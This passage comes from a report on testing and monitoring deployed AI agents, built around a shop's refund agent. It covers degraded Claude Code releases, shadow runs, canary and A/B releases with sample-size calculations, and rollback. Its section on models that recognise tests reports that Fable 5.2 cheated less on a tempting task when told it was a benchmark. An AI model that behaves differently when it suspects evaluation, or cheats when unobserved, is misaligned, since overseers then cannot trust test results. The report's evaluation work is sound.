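Similarly, user feedback looks better at catching faults than it is, because faults that nobody noticed don't appear in published reports. The developers also have reputations to protect and chose what to disclose. The incidents can therefore show how faults escape but not how often this happens.

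Three changes to the harness and prompt were enough to make Claude Code worse, which confirms that both matter, as the design view holds. But careful construction didn't prevent the decline. Experienced engineers wrote and reviewed the change that deleted old reasoning, and its purpose was sensible.

The evidence for testing before release is stronger than a list of missed faults suggests. A broader evaluation found the harmful line in Claude Code's prompt, and a few runs would have exposed GPT-4's extra quote marks. Most of the missed faults had no test to catch them, were hidden by noisy results, or arose only in the live service. More runs would help only with the noise.

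Better models would have helped in one case. When Anthropic later gave the faulty Claude Code change to its automatic reviewer, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. But a better model can't protect against faults in the servers that run it. In the 2025 incident, Claude's ability to recover from mistakes made the faults harder to detect.

Live feedback did the most to reveal these problems, which is evidence in its favour, but it was slow. The routing fault lasted about a month before the first correction, and Claude Code users worked with lower reasoning effort for almost five weeks. OpenAI needed only a few days, but it had two advantages that a shop with 50 refund requests a day lacks: an enormous number of users and a change they could see in ordinary conversation.

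### Models that recognise a test

Even a broad test set may not predict how an agent behaves in use if the model can detect that it is being tested. Models released in 2026 often identify a situation as a possible test, and some behave differently as a result.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, compared with other recent Claude models, this one more often expresses suspicion that it is being tested, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether such suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

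peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers some tentative evidence. On one task designed to tempt a model into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1. This was a quick experiment on an unusual task, so it doesn't show how much ordinary test scores are off.

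For the shop, the risk is greatest in tests of whether the agent keeps to its rules. Recognising a test doesn't help a model read a blurred photograph of a vase, but it could make the agent more careful about the 100-dollar limit, or less careful if it treats the refunds as fictional. Two models could get the same test score but behave differently in use because only one of them recognised the test.

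The shop can make its tests more realistic by basing them on past conversations, with private details replaced, and by not naming customers "Test User". It should also compare its test results with a random sample of live sessions. If the agent breaks no rules in 500 test runs but breaks them in five of 500 similar live sessions, the test score probably overstates the agent's reliability, whether the cause is test awareness or a difference between the test and live cases.

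### What live methods add and what they cost

Each method for checking an agent in live use covers a different gap:

| Method | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned model and harness versions | No change when an alias moves or the harness updates itself | Versions expire, and the servers can still change |
| Scheduled reruns of a fixed suite | Evidence of a change in the service | Small changes need many runs |
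| Shadow runs | Real requests without real effects | The new version's actions have no real consequences to respond to |
| Canary release | Fewer customers exposed to a severe fault | Too few sessions to detect a rare fault quickly |
| A/B test | A fair comparison on real customers | Customers bear the errors, and the measure may be wrong |
| Rollback | A quick end to further harm | The old version must still exist, and past actions remain |

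Scheduled reruns should go through the same service that customers use, because a separate test server might not have the fault. Even if nothing changes, a weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate will fail two or three times a year, so the shop should repeat a failed check before acting on it.

In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a common way of setting a monitor's alarm limit wrongly flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the highest risk group. This happened because the data used to set the limit and the data the monitor later checked had different sample sizes. Setting the limit with the same calculation used in live monitoring removed the problem.

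In a shadow run, the shop copies each live request to the new version but doesn't show its output to the customer. This roughly doubles the cost of model use and suits a service that only answers questions. It is much less useful for an agent whose actions have effects. The shop can't let both versions refund the vase, so the new version's payment tool has to return a made-up result. The two conversations can also diverge. If the old version asks for a photograph and the new one asks for an order number, the customer will answer only the old version, and from then on the shop is no longer testing the new version on a real conversation. Shadow runs can still show which action the new version would take first, and whether it would check the customer's identity before trying to pay.

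A canary release lets the new version act for only a small share of customers. If the shop chooses those customers at random, it can run an A/B test at the same time.

Suppose serious failures, such as payments to the wrong person, occur in 1% of sessions on the old model, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 2%. With equal groups, 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula for comparing two versions gives

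$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.02\times0.98)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}500$$

sessions on each version. At 10,000 requests a month, an even split would take about 15 days. If the failure rate really has doubled, the new version will have about 50 serious failures in that time, 25 more than the old one would have had.

If only 5% of customers get the new version, the larger group on the old one makes the comparison more precise, so about 1,700 sessions on the new version are enough. But collecting them takes almost three and a half months, longer than Anthropic's 60-day notice period. The new version would also cause about 17 extra serious failures before the shop had a result, not many fewer than with an even split. A small canary is therefore a slow way to detect a small rise in failures, but it is much better at limiting the harm from a large one. If the new version fails in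 20% of sessions, the shop will see about ten failures among the first 50 customers and can stop there.

These figures assume that the shop finds every serious failure. If it relies on complaints and customers report only one in five, the rates it sees will be 0.2% and 0.4%, and it will need about 12,800 sessions on each version. Checking every session against the payments table can save months of waiting.

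Rollback is useful only if the shop has decided beforehand what will trigger it and has kept the old prompt and harness ready to run with the old model. It doesn't recover money already paid out. While a new version is on trial, the shop could delay its refunds by a day so that someone has time to cancel a wrong one.
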